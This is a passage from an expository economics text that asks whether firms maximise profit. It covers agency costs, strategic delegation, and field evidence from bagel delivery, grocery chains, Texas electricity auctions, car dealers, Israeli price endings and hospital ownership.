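Even if the owners agree on an objective, other people have to pursue it. In *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the basic problem is that a manager who owns only part of a company pays only part of the cost of their own perks. If they spend £1,000 of the company's money on a nicer office, a sole owner loses £1,000, a manager with 95% of the shares loses £950, and one with 1% loses £10. Jensen and Meckling thought the bigger problem was probably that a manager with a small stake has less reason to put effort into finding profitable new ventures or learning a new technology.

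Jensen and Meckling defined *agency costs* as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring the owners, and the value that is still lost despite this spending. Investors who expect these costs pay less for their shares, so the founder who sells the shares bears the loss. This is why companies that fall short of maximum value can still raise money. They argued that the problem arises in competitive industries as well as monopolies, which makes sense if rivals with outside shareholders have the same costs.

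Jensen and Meckling rejected the habit of treating the firm as an individual with objectives of its own. They described it as a "legal fiction" that connects many contracts, and saw its behaviour as the outcome of a process, much as the price of wheat is the outcome of trading in a market.

Owners can try to close the gap by paying for results, but only for results they can measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited time, so a reward for test scores gives them a reason to spend less of it on curiosity or clear writing. Factory workers paid by the piece can likewise neglect quality or wear out the machines. If the unmeasured work matters enough, and people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage.

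This would explain why a newspaper might pay freelances by the word and staff reporters a salary, and why franchise owners have strong financial incentives while the managers of identical company-owned shops often have none. Predictions of what a sales department will do should therefore take into account its bonus formula, which may differ a good deal from the company's profit.

### A coalition with several targets

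In a 1963 book on how firms make decisions, Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who bargain over its goals. They thought this bargaining usually produces a set of targets rather than a single objective. Each target is set at a level that the people concerned will accept, and managers attend to whichever one they are currently missing. Departments within a government bargain in a similar way.

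Suppose the ferry company's finance director insists on a profit of at least 2,100 a day, and its sales director insists on at least 60 passengers. If an extra passenger costs the company nothing and a fare of p attracts 100 − p passengers, any fare from 30 to 40 meets both targets. The most profitable fare, 50, does not, because it attracts only 50 passengers. If the current fare is already between 30 and 40, the company will probably keep it, so a forecaster who knows the targets can predict the range but not the fare.

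If demand then falls to 90 − p, the company can earn at most 2,025. No fare meets the profit target, so the managers start searching, as Simon's satisficers would. Cyert and March expected them to find savings, because in good years a coalition allows its members more than it needs to, such as extra staff or generous budgets. They called this surplus *organisational slack*, and a maximiser would have none. If a company in trouble can cut its costs sharply without new technology or lost output, it was probably not maximising profit before.

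### Owners who do not want their managers to maximise profit

In all of these cases, people fail to pursue profit because they want something else or cannot agree. In *strategic delegation*, by contrast, an owner who wants only profit gives the manager another aim in order to change how a rival behaves.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider owners who reward their managers for α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue. If α is 1, the manager wants profit. If α is lower, the manager behaves as if each unit cost less to produce than it does.

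Suppose one owner on the two-company ferry route changes the manager's contract, and the rival's manager knows this. The owner's best choice of α, the weight on profit, is −1.25, which here means rewarding the manager for revenue plus 12.5 per ticket sold. The manager sells 45 tickets, and the rival's most profitable response is to cut back to 22.5. The owner earns 1,012.5, more than if the manager had aimed to maximise profit.

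| Managers | Tickets sold | Fare | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both profit-minded | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 |
| One sales-minded | 45 and 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 and 506.25 |
| Both sales-minded | 36 and 36 | 28 | 648 and 648 |

The other owner can do the same. If both choose their contracts this way, they settle on an α of −0.8 and earn 648 each, less than if neither had. But an owner who went back to rewarding profit alone would earn only 576. Fershtman and Judd concluded that profit-seeking owners will "almost never" tell their managers to maximise profit. Sklivas (1987) independently reached a similar result.

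John Vickers had made the same point in 1985 with managers who care about relative profit, as Armstrong and Huck explain. A manager who wants to maximise the company's profit lead over its rival will sell 45 tickets on this route whatever the rival does. The owner earns 1,012.5 if the rival's manager maximises profit. If both managers maximise their lead, they sell 90 tickets between them, the fare falls to 10 and neither company makes a profit.

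These results depend on how the firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and choose prices instead of quantities, each owner wants a manager who will keep prices high, because the rival will then raise its prices too. Owners therefore penalise managers for sales, and both owners earn more than they would with managers who maximised profit. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, showed that price and quantity competition lead to the same outcome if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives.

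In *Sales or Profits?*, Brady (2025) compared managers who maximise only sales or only profit, and found that both firms are drawn into the losing outcome only when costs are relatively low. If each ferry passenger cost 40 to carry and the rival's manager maximised profit, an owner would earn about 311 with a manager who maximised revenue and 400 with one who maximised profit, so the owner would have no reason to choose the revenue maximiser.

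The evidence that owners do this is weak. Armstrong and Huck describe an experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann in which managers facing an aggressive rival did not cut back as the theory requires. On the ferry route, if one company aggressively sells 45 tickets and the other keeps selling 30, the first earns 675, down from 900. Chopin's *Executive compensation in oligopolies* tested the theory on managers' actual pay and did not confirm its predictions. Strategic delegation shows that a firm may not maximise profit even when its owners want only profit, but it is probably not a common reason for firms to depart from profit.

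### When a group acts as one

A group is most like a unitary actor when one person controls it. Google and Facebook gave their founders lasting control through shares with extra votes, and some AI developers have their own control structures. When one person has control, a forecaster has to work out what that person wants, which may not be profit.

It can be hard to tell from a record of decisions who that person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee member who has no opinions and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three, this member is always on the winning side, and so counts as a dictator in Arrow's technical sense despite having no influence.

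A group that nobody controls can still act as if it had a single objective when its members agree about the available options. All three factions on the ferry board would reject a 15% loan if another bank offered the same terms at 8%, because the saving would leave more money for any project. The profit assumption should therefore work better for decisions that increase the organisation's money than for decisions about who gets it. Discussion may also help, since Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that it sometimes brings people's rankings closer to the single-line pattern that prevents cycles.

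The group also needs its employees to carry out its decisions, which is easier to ensure when it can see what they are doing. The ferry board can easily check whether the ticket office is charging the agreed fare, but not how carefully the engineers look after the engines. Even if every director wants profit, the fare is more likely than the maintenance to serve that aim.

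## Field data on business decisions

To measure how much profit a company gives up, a researcher usually has to estimate what one more unit costs the company and how many customers it would lose by charging more. A few businesses are easier to check because their costs are simple or on public record, or because they had to choose from a short written list of options.

### Bagels and groceries

*Bagels and donuts for sale* (Levitt, 2016) analysed records of more than 80,000 deliveries, made over twelve years by a company that took bagels and doughnuts to offices. An economist trained at MIT ran the company. Every day it decided how many bagels to take to each customer. Another bagel is worth taking if the chance of selling it, multiplied by the price, is more than it costs. If a bagel costs 30 cents and sells for $1, for example, the company should keep adding bagels until the chance of selling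 the last one falls to 30%.

Levitt found that the company was extremely good at choosing quantities but set its prices too low. The same owner, with the same training and motives, was therefore close to maximising profit in one decision but not in the other. The likely reason is that the owner could see quantity mistakes in each day's leftovers, but could learn what a higher price would earn only by charging one.

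A grocery chain faces a harder pricing problem, because a price that suits one shop may not suit another. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2017) covers 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores belonging to 64 chains. Within the average chain, customers' income per head was about $23,100 at a shop near the bottom of the chain's income range and $41,600 at one near the top. Poorer customers react more strongly to prices, so a profit-maximising chain would charge them less.

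How much less depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated it for each shop from weekly prices and sales. Because a chain might cut a price just when local demand was changing, they relied on price changes that the chain was also making in other parts of the country. If the elasticity is η, the most profitable price is

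η/(1 + η) × the cost of one more unit.

In a typical chain, shops near the two ends of the range of price sensitivity have elasticities of −2.22 and −2.81. To maximise profit, the first should charge 1.82 times its cost and the second 1.55 times. The shop with the less price-sensitive customers should therefore charge 17% more than the other, but it charged 0.4% more.

Even that small gap may exaggerate the difference, because the data record each week's average price paid, and shoppers in poor areas buy more on the days when a product is on offer. DellaVigna and Gentzkow had better records for one large grocer. Once they allowed for offers and coupons, the share of identical prices in pairs of its shops rose from 47.5% to 81.4%. Chains also stocked much the same range of products in rich and poor areas, so they were not adjusting their range instead of their prices.

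According to the model, the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by setting the best price in each shop. Grocers keep only a few cents of every dollar they take, so 1.6% of revenue is a large share of profit. Using typical margins for the trade, DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that completely uniform prices cost the median chain 11.7% of its profit, more than twice Varian's 5% margin.

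The same model explains differences between chains well. If chains maximised profit, a 10% difference in the ideal price would go with a 10% difference in the actual price. The actual difference was 8.3% between chains and 0.9% between shops in the same chain. The profit assumption would therefore help predict that a chain serving rich suburbs will charge more than one serving poor towns, but it would be nearly useless for predicting which of a chain's own shops are more expensive.

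### Power auctions in Texas

Electricity generators are a good test case because researchers can work out their costs from how much fuel each power station burns and that day's fuel price. Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Generators sold most of their power through private contracts, but 2–5% went through an auction that corrected last-minute mismatches between supply and demand. Each firm submitted a schedule showing how much more or less it would generate at each price. A firm could gain by producing more, but also by cutting back when the auction price was below its own costs, because it could then buy power to meet its contracts for less than it would cost to generate.

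Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, worked out the best bid schedule for each firm. They subtracted its rivals' bids from total demand to find how much it could have sold at each price, then found the point where selling slightly more would have added as much to its costs as to its revenue. They repeated this for higher and lower levels of demand to get the full schedule. They then scored each firm's actual bids on a scale where 0% is what it would have earned by staying out of the auction and 100% is what it would have earned with the best schedule.

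| Firm | Attainable gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| Brownsville | $343 | $173 | 50% |
| Bryan | $488 | $221 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| Guadalupe | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |

Large firms generally did better than small ones, with big exceptions. TXU owned the most generating capacity but scored half as much as Reliant, while Brownsville and Bryan, two small city-owned utilities, came second and third. Of the 35 firms, 26 scored below 30%, and two of those would have earned more by not taking part.

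The usual mistake was to demand too large a margin. One evening in May 2002, Guadalupe had a generator that could raise or lower its output at a marginal cost of $28 per megawatt-hour. It offered no extra power until the price reached $33, and would not cut back until the price fell to $11. Bids like these kept many firms out of auctions in which they could have made money.

The firms could have done better using public information. The grid operator published the combined bids of all firms two days after each auction, so a firm could subtract its own bids to find its rivals' combined bids. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule of responding to rivals' bids from three days earlier. It would have earned the average firm $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best schedule in hindsight. Every firm except Reliant did significantly worse than the rule.

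The scores cover only a small part of each firm's business. If the firms sold the rest of their power on the best possible terms, their overall performance would average 80%, and Reliant's would be 98%. But even in this small market, the firms' errors cost other people money. When a firm priced a cheap power station out of the auction, the grid operator had to use a more expensive one. On the days with complete cost data, the auctioned power cost $6,303 an hour more to generate than necessary. The six best bidders caused $1,203 of this by using their market power, and the other firms' poor bidding caused $5,100. An analyst who assumed that every firm was maximising profit would have wrongly attributed the whole $6,303 to market power.

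In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues later tried to predict the errors in the same market. They used a *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which firms differ in how well they understand their rivals. A firm at the bottom level offers only enough power to meet its existing contracts. A firm at the next level assumes that all its rivals do this and chooses the most profitable response. Firms at higher levels expect their rivals to be a mixture of the levels below them. Every firm above the bottom level maximises profit, but its beliefs about its rivals may be too simple.

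Larger firms were at higher levels of sophistication, and managers' academic training made a smaller difference. A two-month shutdown of a nuclear plant then tested the model in a new situation, because the remaining firms gained more influence over the price. Only the more sophisticated firms recognised this. The model predicted profits during the shutdown better than a model in which every firm responded perfectly to its rivals. So a forecaster who knows which firms are unsophisticated can do better than one who assumes that they all maximise, even though the firms' motives have not changed.

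### Two bonus contracts

Researchers do not need to estimate demand when a contract sets out a company's options. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,170 American dealers for one carmaker from 2017 to 2019. At the start of each year, a dealer could join a bonus scheme at one of two levels. The basic level cost $20,000 a year, and the premium level cost $40,000 and paid more for each vehicle sold.

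In 2017, for example, a dealer that sold 10% more than its monthly target earned $350 per vehicle at the basic level and $500 at the premium level. At 60 vehicles a month, the premium level would bring in another $108,000 a year for an extra fee of $20,000. In 2018 and 2019 the choice was even simpler, because the premium level doubled both the fee and the bonuses. If the basic level was profitable, the premium level was twice as profitable, and if the basic level lost money, the dealer should not have joined, so only a dealer that disliked risk had a reason to choose the basic level.

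Huffman and colleagues used each dealer's actual sales to calculate what it would have earned under each option. Dealers that joined the scheme made a less profitable choice in 20% of cases, at an average cost of $18,453 a year. Most of these dealers chose too low a level. Of all participants, 11.9% would have earned more at the premium level, 7.3% by staying out, and only 0.9% by moving down to the basic level.

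The loss averages about $3,700 a year across all participants, including those that chose correctly. The contracts paid dealers an average of $298,265 a year, so the profit assumption overstates their income from the scheme by only about 1%, even though it gets one choice in five wrong. The assumption also predicted earnings much better than conduct in the case of the ferry fares.

### Whether the losses are real

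Some of these apparent mistakes may have been sensible decisions that turned out badly, because the car dealers had to choose before they knew their sales. Huffman and colleagues therefore calculated how large a fall in sales a dealer would have had to expect to justify choosing the basic level. Among dealers that lost between $10,000 and $20,000 by choosing it, the typical dealer would have had to expect a fall of at least 14%. Sales fall by more than that in 21.5% of cases, so some of these dealers were probably being cautious. Among those that lost between $50,000 and $60,000, the figure was more than 27%, and falls that large happen in only 4.8% of cases. Since upgrading can never cost more than the extra $20,000 fee, dislike of risk is not a convincing explanation for these larger losses.

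Risk aversion doesn't explain the Texas bids either. A Texas generator could offer a different quantity at each price, so it could choose its best response to high demand and to low demand separately. It never had to give up profit in one situation to protect itself in another, so its attitude to risk should not have affected its bids.

A better defence of the small generators is that bidding well is expensive. One market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, which is $114 for every hour of the year. They concluded that small firms might reasonably decide against it. But Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that the best bids would have added between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year to each firm's profits. These figures are probably too high, because they are based on every hour of the year being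 as busy as the early evening, but even a third of the lowest figure would cover the annual running costs.

The explanation may or may not be adequate, but it isn't circular, because the cost estimate came from someone in the market rather than from the errors it is meant to explain.

Grocery chains say that charging different prices in different shops would anger customers. The British supermarket Asda told a competition inquiry that giving up its national pricing policy would be "commercial suicide". DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubted that this was the main reason American chains charge uniform prices. Hardly anyone would notice that a shop in Akron, Ohio, charged less than one in Milwaukee. The most profitable policy would mostly mean discounts for poorer areas, which is easier to defend than the reverse. Starbucks and McDonald's vary their prices by location without much protest, and some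 grocery chains that sell petrol vary its price from shop to shop.

They also considered whether a chain might charge uniform prices to avoid starting local price wars, much as an owner might give a manager unusual incentives to influence a rival. If so, prices at shops with no competitors nearby should have fit local demand more closely, but they didn't.

The industry insiders DellaVigna and Gentzkow interviewed gave more ordinary reasons. One consultant said that when computers made sophisticated pricing possible in the 1990s, firms had to choose whether to improve their overall prices and sales promotions or to vary prices between shops, and they chose the first. A former executive said a manager with budgets and regional targets to meet would tell a pricing expert, "Your science does not solve my job." DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspected that such inertia mattered more than brand image,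 but they could not prove it.

Long-run demand is harder to measure. Shoppers may stock up when a product is cheap, so weekly sales could exaggerate how much they would react to a permanent price change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow checked this with 114 shops that moved from one chain to another. The shops quickly adopted their new owners' prices, which made some products permanently cheaper and others permanently more expensive. The elasticity over the following year was −1.42, compared with −1.99 from weekly data for the same shops. Shops with the most price-sensitive customers on one measure also tended to have them on the other, so chains still had a good reason to charge different prices in different shops.

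A later experiment cast doubt on this method. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, worked with a Midwestern grocer that set 389,890 prices at random in 82 shops over 35 weeks. The random prices gave an average elasticity of −0.34. Ordinary price changes at 34 other shops gave about −2.0, and none of the standard corrections closed the gap, including the one DellaVigna and Gentzkow used.

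If the elasticity is −0.34, a 10% price rise reduces sales by only about 3%, so the shop takes in more money while buying less stock. A profit maximiser would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive to it. Bray and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt the $16.1 million figure, but their result does not support the view that grocers maximise profit. Either grocers charge much too little, or low prices increase profit in a way the experiment did not measure, such as by persuading people to do their weekly shopping there. Prices within chains are clearly uniform, since this can be observed without estimating demand, but how much money the chains lose as a result is much less certain.

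### Responses to incentives

Three well-known studies suggest that the assumption that firms maximise profit can predict well how they respond to a change, even if their choices are not the most profitable.

Ryan Kellogg's 2014 study of oil drilling in Texas examined how companies respond to uncertainty about the future oil price. A company cannot get its money back after drilling a well, so it has more reason to wait when the future price is uncertain. Suppose a well costs $10 million and is equally likely to produce oil worth $16 million or $6 million, depending on next year's price. Drilling now earns $1 million on average. Waiting a year and drilling only if the price is high earns $6 million half the time, or $3 million on average. If the oil would instead be worth either $11.5 million or $10.5 million, the company would drill in both cases and gain nothing by waiting.

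Kellogg measured uncertainty using the prices of oil options, which rise when traders expect the oil price to move a lot. When uncertainty rose, companies drilled less, and the drop was about as large as a model of a profit-maximising driller predicted.

Eric Zou (2021) used the assumption that companies maximise profit to look for behaviour they would not want to admit to. Many American air-quality monitors operated on only one day in six, and regulators published the schedule in advance. Satellite measurements showed that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off, especially when an area was at risk of breaking federal limits. Polluters who cared about clean air for its own sake would have had no reason to pollute less on monitored days. But companies may not deserve all the blame, since cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local officials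 were helping to keep the readings down.

Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) used internal documents disclosed in court to study why the chemical company DuPont released C8, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, from a plant in West Virginia. The pollution eventually cost the company around a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales argued that polluting was the profitable choice, given a reasonable estimate at the time of the chance of being caught, and that neither ignorance nor poor oversight explained the decision.

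Whether polluting is profitable depends on delay as well as secrecy. Suppose a company can save $20 million now by polluting, but might have to pay $200 million in 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, the future payment is worth about $43 million today, so polluting is profitable if the chance of having to pay is below 47%.

DuPont's decision is a conflict case in which private documents show the motive, but it is a single case, and it came to light because the company got into trouble. A company that chose the cleaner process in similar circumstances would probably never have faced a lawsuit that revealed its reasoning. The conclusion also depends on what estimate of the risk was reasonable, which researchers have to judge with hindsight.

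Firms do not respond to every incentive in this way. A grocery chain that charges the same price everywhere will barely change its prices when a local economy collapses, even though its customers there are suddenly poorer. DellaVigna and Gentzkow pointed out that this probably made the recession that began in 2007 harder on the areas where house prices fell most. The less sophisticated Texas generators likewise failed to take advantage of the nuclear shutdown. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether anyone in the company is watching what has changed.

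### Stakes and scale

Firms make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. Car dealers that stood to gain $100,000 or more from the premium contract almost always chose it. When the basic contract would have been almost $20,000 better, about half of dealers still chose the premium one. Grocery chains with more to gain varied their prices more, and the total dollar gain mattered rather than the gain as a percentage of profit. This makes sense if better pricing has a fixed cost, such as a team of analysts, that a large chain can spread over more shops.

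The Texas generators show a similar pattern. Among firms that did their own bidding, scores were about 9 percentage points higher for each extra 100 megawatts that a firm could profitably have sold. Reliant also submitted much more detailed bids, using an average of 22 of the 40 steps allowed in a schedule, while no other firm that did its own bidding used more than 13. Simple schedules accounted for only part of the lost profit. TXU used about 12 steps, and Hortaçsu and Puller calculated that it earned only 60% of what it could have earned with a schedule that simple.

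Large companies can also fail to maximise profit, as TXU's score suggests. The grocery chains are another example. They include some of the largest companies in the country, and they change thousands of prices every week. A large organisation can afford specialists, but it also has more people who can block what the specialists recommend. DellaVigna and Gentzkow heard of opposition from teams that would have to do the extra work and get little of the benefit. Size probably helps most with decisions that a single team can make and carry out, such as a trading desk's bids.

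### Feedback

A reform in Israel shows how firms can follow a profitable rule without understanding it. Shoppers pay too much attention to the first digit of a price, so 4.99 looks much cheaper than 5.00. In 2014 the government banned prices that required discontinued coins, so shops had to round every price to a multiple of 0.10 shekels. The best replacement for 4.99 was now 4.90. In research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, Avner Strulov-Shlain used supermarket data from 2013 to 2015 to test whether shops realised this.

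Before the reform, about 45% of prices ended in 99 and almost none ended in 00, which is how a firm that understood its customers would price. After it, about 40% of prices moved to endings of 90, but 20% moved to 00. Shops that changed a price from 4.99 to 5.00 sold 5–9% less than they would have at 4.90. Suppose a shop pays 2.50 for a product and can sell 1,000 units at 4.90, for a profit of 2,400. If it loses 7% of those sales by charging 5.00, its profit is 2,325, about 3% less.

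Across all products, firms lost about 0.75 percentage points of profit immediately after the reform, and recovered it within a year. The share of prices ending in 00 fell from 20% to between 5% and 8% over that year, and to about 3% by 2018–2019. Some chains switched abruptly, as if someone had noticed the problem. By the end of the adjustment, their pricing was better than before the reform.

Strulov-Shlain, quoted in Chicago Booth's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing*, thinks the firms had been relying on "incomplete or incoherent models and heuristic rules". They had never needed to try other price endings, so they had not learned why 99 worked. Machlup's driver may be in the same position on an unfamiliar road. An as-if maximiser can stop behaving like one as soon as conditions change, which is often when people want a forecast. In Israel, a forecaster who assumed that firms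 maximise profit would have been wrong about many prices in the first month and right about most of them a year later.

The supermarkets learned quickly because they set many prices and could compare the results. The Texas generators had an auction every hour but made much less progress. Hortaçsu and Puller found that scores rose by about 3 percentage points every 100 days, and several bidders said they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done. Hortaçsu and colleagues found essentially no change in the capacity that firms offered between the first year and the second. Frequent decisions are therefore not enough for firms to learn quickly if nobody compares the outcome with what another choice would have earned.

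Experience seems to help car dealers, who choose a contract only once a year. New dealers made the less profitable choice 33% of the time, compared with 20% for established ones. This could mean that dealers learn, or that the worst new ones close.

### Competition

The car dealers also provide unusually direct evidence about competition, because some had many rivals nearby and others had hardly any. Huffman and colleagues estimated that dealers would choose wrongly 16% of the time in a perfectly competitive market and 34% of the time under a monopoly. Competitive markets might differ in other ways, so they also compared each dealer with itself over time. Dealers made fewer mistakes when they faced more competition, although on two of the four measures of competition the result could plausibly have been due to chance.

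To test whether selection explained this, Huffman and colleagues excluded the 461 dealers that closed during the period, and found that competition reduced mistakes by about as much among the survivors. Dealers with more competition were also no more likely to close. Competition had apparently made managers pay more attention, as Machlup would have expected. Three years is a short time to observe selection, but selection was slow in Texas too, where only one of the generators that Hortaçsu and colleagues analysed had changed hands by 2005, after four years of trading.

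Even in the most competitive quarter of cases, the dealers chose wrongly 17% of the time, and their average mistake cost about as much as in other cases. Grocery chains with more competitors nearby were also no more likely to vary their prices between shops. A chain with uniform prices has little to fear from rivals that price the same way, and managers who copy their competitors will not learn from them that another policy would earn more.

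## Comparisons of for-profit, non-profit and government-owned organisations

If a stated mission changes what an organisation does, the difference should show in health care, where non-profits, companies and governments all do the same work. In 2005, 65% of American general hospitals outside rural areas were non-profit, 19% were for-profit and 16% were government-owned (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007, *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*). A non-profit may earn a surplus, but it has no shareholders and may not pay the surplus to the people who control it.

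Comparing simple averages for each type of owner would mislead, because owners choose where to operate. Edward Norton and Douglas Staiger found in 1994 that non-profit and for-profit hospitals in similar places gave similar amounts of charity care, but that for-profits were located where fewer people needed it. Researchers therefore need to separate the effect of ownership from that of location, and the studies below vary a good deal in how well they do so.

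### Extra money for treating the poor

At the start of the 1990s, California began to pay extra to hospitals where low-income patients made up more than about a quarter of the work. These hospitals received an additional sum for each day they cared for someone covered by Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for the poor. They did not receive this payment for uninsured patients, who were often just as poor.

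The threshold created a strong incentive. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, of whom 2,400 have Medi-Cal, and the extra payment averages $1,000 per Medi-Cal patient. Its Medi-Cal share is 24%, so it gets no extra payment. If it attracts another 140 Medi-Cal patients, it passes the 25% threshold and collects the payment on all 2,540, which works out to about $18,000 for each additional patient.

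Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used this change to test three ideas about ownership. Non-profits might behave just like for-profits, in which case both would pursue the money equally. Non-profit managers might care more about the poor, in which case they would spend the proceeds on care. Or the important difference might be whether a hospital can keep what it earns, which would set government hospitals apart from both kinds of private hospital.

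Private hospitals, both for-profit and non-profit, sought Medi-Cal patients and drew many of them away from government hospitals, but did not compete for the uninsured in the same way. The non-profits responded as strongly as the for-profits, while government hospitals hardly responded. The patients who remained in government hospitals were more likely to be uninsured.

Duggan's explanation is that government hospitals had a *soft budget constraint*, a term the economist János Kornai introduced for socialist firms that could count on the state to cover their losses. Local governments in California covered their hospitals' losses, but Duggan found that they also reduced their subsidies by almost as much as the hospitals gained. Suppose a county hospital costs $100 million a year to run, earns $70 million and gets the other $30 million from the county. If it earns an extra $5 million and the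 county cuts its subsidy to $25 million, the hospital is no better off. Its managers might want money as much as anyone, but they have no reason to change which patients they treat.

The non-profits kept their money, so this is a good test of what an organisation does with a windfall. They put most of it into financial assets, and Duggan found that the programme did not improve the health of the poor. He concluded that the people who ran private non-profits were "no more altruistic" than those who ran for-profits.

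That conclusion is a little too strong. A hospital devoted to the poor might also save the money if it expected the state to cancel the programme, as Dutta and Radner's cautious firm holds cash to survive. But caution does not explain why non-profits competed for insured poor patients and left the uninsured to the county.

State legislators wrote the new rule, and Duggan compared how each kind of hospital changed after it, so lasting differences between hospitals, such as location, cannot explain the result. However, hospitals may have differed in how easily they could respond. A private hospital with empty beds and a pleasant maternity ward could attract Medi-Cal patients more easily than a crowded county hospital could, whatever their managers wanted.

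### Services that lose money

Hospitals often cannot legally turn away patients who pay little, but they can decide which services to offer. Heart surgery is usually profitable because most patients are well insured. Emergency psychiatric care usually loses money because many patients are poor and insurers pay little for it.

In a 2022 study of 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019, Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols found that services which tend to lose money were 6.2 percentage points more common at non-profits, and 9 points more common at government hospitals, than at similar for-profits, Healthcare Dive reported. But all three kinds favoured profitable services. For-profits were 31.5% more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3% for non-profits and 22.2% for government hospitals. Someone who assumed that non-profits wanted profit would usually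 predict the direction of their preference correctly but somewhat overestimate its size.

Horwitz and Nichols adjusted these figures for differences between hospitals and between the areas they serve. The adjustment matters because non-profits are larger on average, and so more likely to offer any given service (Healthcare Economist, 2022). Availability also varies by type of hospital. In unadjusted 2022 figures from the AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, 28.3% of for-profits, 29.9% of non-profits and 54.3% of non-profit teaching hospitals offered psychiatric services. Adjustment can only account for differences that researchers have measured, so some of the 6.2-point gap may still be unrelated to ownership.

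Horwitz and Nichols's earlier paper used a less direct test, based on how a non-profit's services depend on who its neighbours are. Economists have proposed several theories of what non-profit hospitals want, and they imply different reactions to having more for-profit hospitals nearby:

| What the non-profit wants | Profitable services | Unprofitable services |
|---|---|---|
| To provide as much care as it can | More | Fewer |
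| To fill gaps in local care | Perhaps more | More |
| Profit, which it passes to its doctors as pay and perks | No change | No change |

A non-profit hospital can start to copy its for-profit neighbours, as in the first row, without changing its aims, because competition leaves it less money to pursue them. Suppose a non-profit makes $6 million a year from heart surgery and spends it all on three services that lose money: psychiatric emergencies ($3 million), a burn unit ($2 million) and an HIV clinic ($1 million). A for-profit then opens nearby and takes a third of the heart surgery profits. The non-profit is now $2 million short, so it has to close the burn unit or open something profitable, such as a scanning centre.

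Horwitz and Nichols tracked 45 hospital services from 1988 to 2005, comparing areas where for-profit hospitals had more than 15% of the market with areas where they had less than 10%. In the areas with more for-profits, non-profit hospitals were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans, but 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV treatment and 6.0 points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care. Different motives do imply different behaviour in this case, although Machlup doubted that knowing managers' motives would yield any predictions.

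Home health care and skilled nursing provide a further check because their profitability changed. Both were lucrative from about 1993 until Congress cut Medicare payments in 1997. During those years, non-profit hospitals with many for-profit hospitals nearby were more likely than other non-profits to offer these services. This difference disappeared after the cut, and in some versions of the analysis these hospitals also dropped the services faster than other non-profits did.

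For-profits may prefer areas where profitable services are in demand, which would produce the same pattern without any influence between neighbours. Horwitz and Nichols controlled for local incomes, ages, education and much else. They also found no clear difference between for-profits in the two kinds of area, which would be surprising if local demand explained everything. Their most demanding test, which compared each city with itself over time, gave only weak support for such influence. Almost none of its results were statistically significant, probably because the for-profit share of a city's hospitals hardly changes. They accept that the study cannot establish cause. In *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), they found the same pattern in the countryside, and again could not tell whether lost revenue or the local market was responsible.

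### Hospitals that changed legal form

When an organisation changes its legal form, as some hospitals and OpenAI have done, researchers can compare its behaviour before and after the change. But non-profit hospitals usually become for-profit after years of poor results, often as a last resort to avoid closing. If such a hospital then cuts services, the cause may be its financial trouble rather than its new owners.

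*Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023) avoids this problem by using differences in state law. Some states require the attorney general to approve a conversion, some require approval from another agency, and some require official permission for major changes of ownership or investment in health care. The paper counts how many of these three requirements each state had in each year, and finds that hospitals were less likely to convert where there were more. If the laws affect hospitals only by making conversion harder, then any change in services that follows a change in the law must be due to conversion. Economists call a factor used in this way an *instrument*.

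The sample contained 5,064 hospitals that were non-profit or government-owned at the start, 509 of which became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. The study found that conversion reduced spending on emergency rooms, the number of days of care for Medicaid patients (Medicaid is the national programme that includes Medi-Cal), and the chance that a hospital employed social workers. Converted hospitals added surgical intensive-care beds, which are profitable, and charged patients more for drugs and supplies. Nearby non-profits had more emergency patients and higher emergency costs.

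The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The study reports them per standard deviation of for-profit status, with emergency spending falling by $55,000 per bed, although the average hospital spends only about $40,000. A yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of at most one half, so an actual conversion is a change of at least two standard deviations. The estimate therefore implies a cut of at least $110,000 per bed, which is impossible for a typical hospital. The researchers suggest that the hospitals whose decisions depended on these laws had unusually large emergency rooms. Simple comparisons without the instrument mostly find smaller effects in the same direction, but show no clear fall in Medicaid care.

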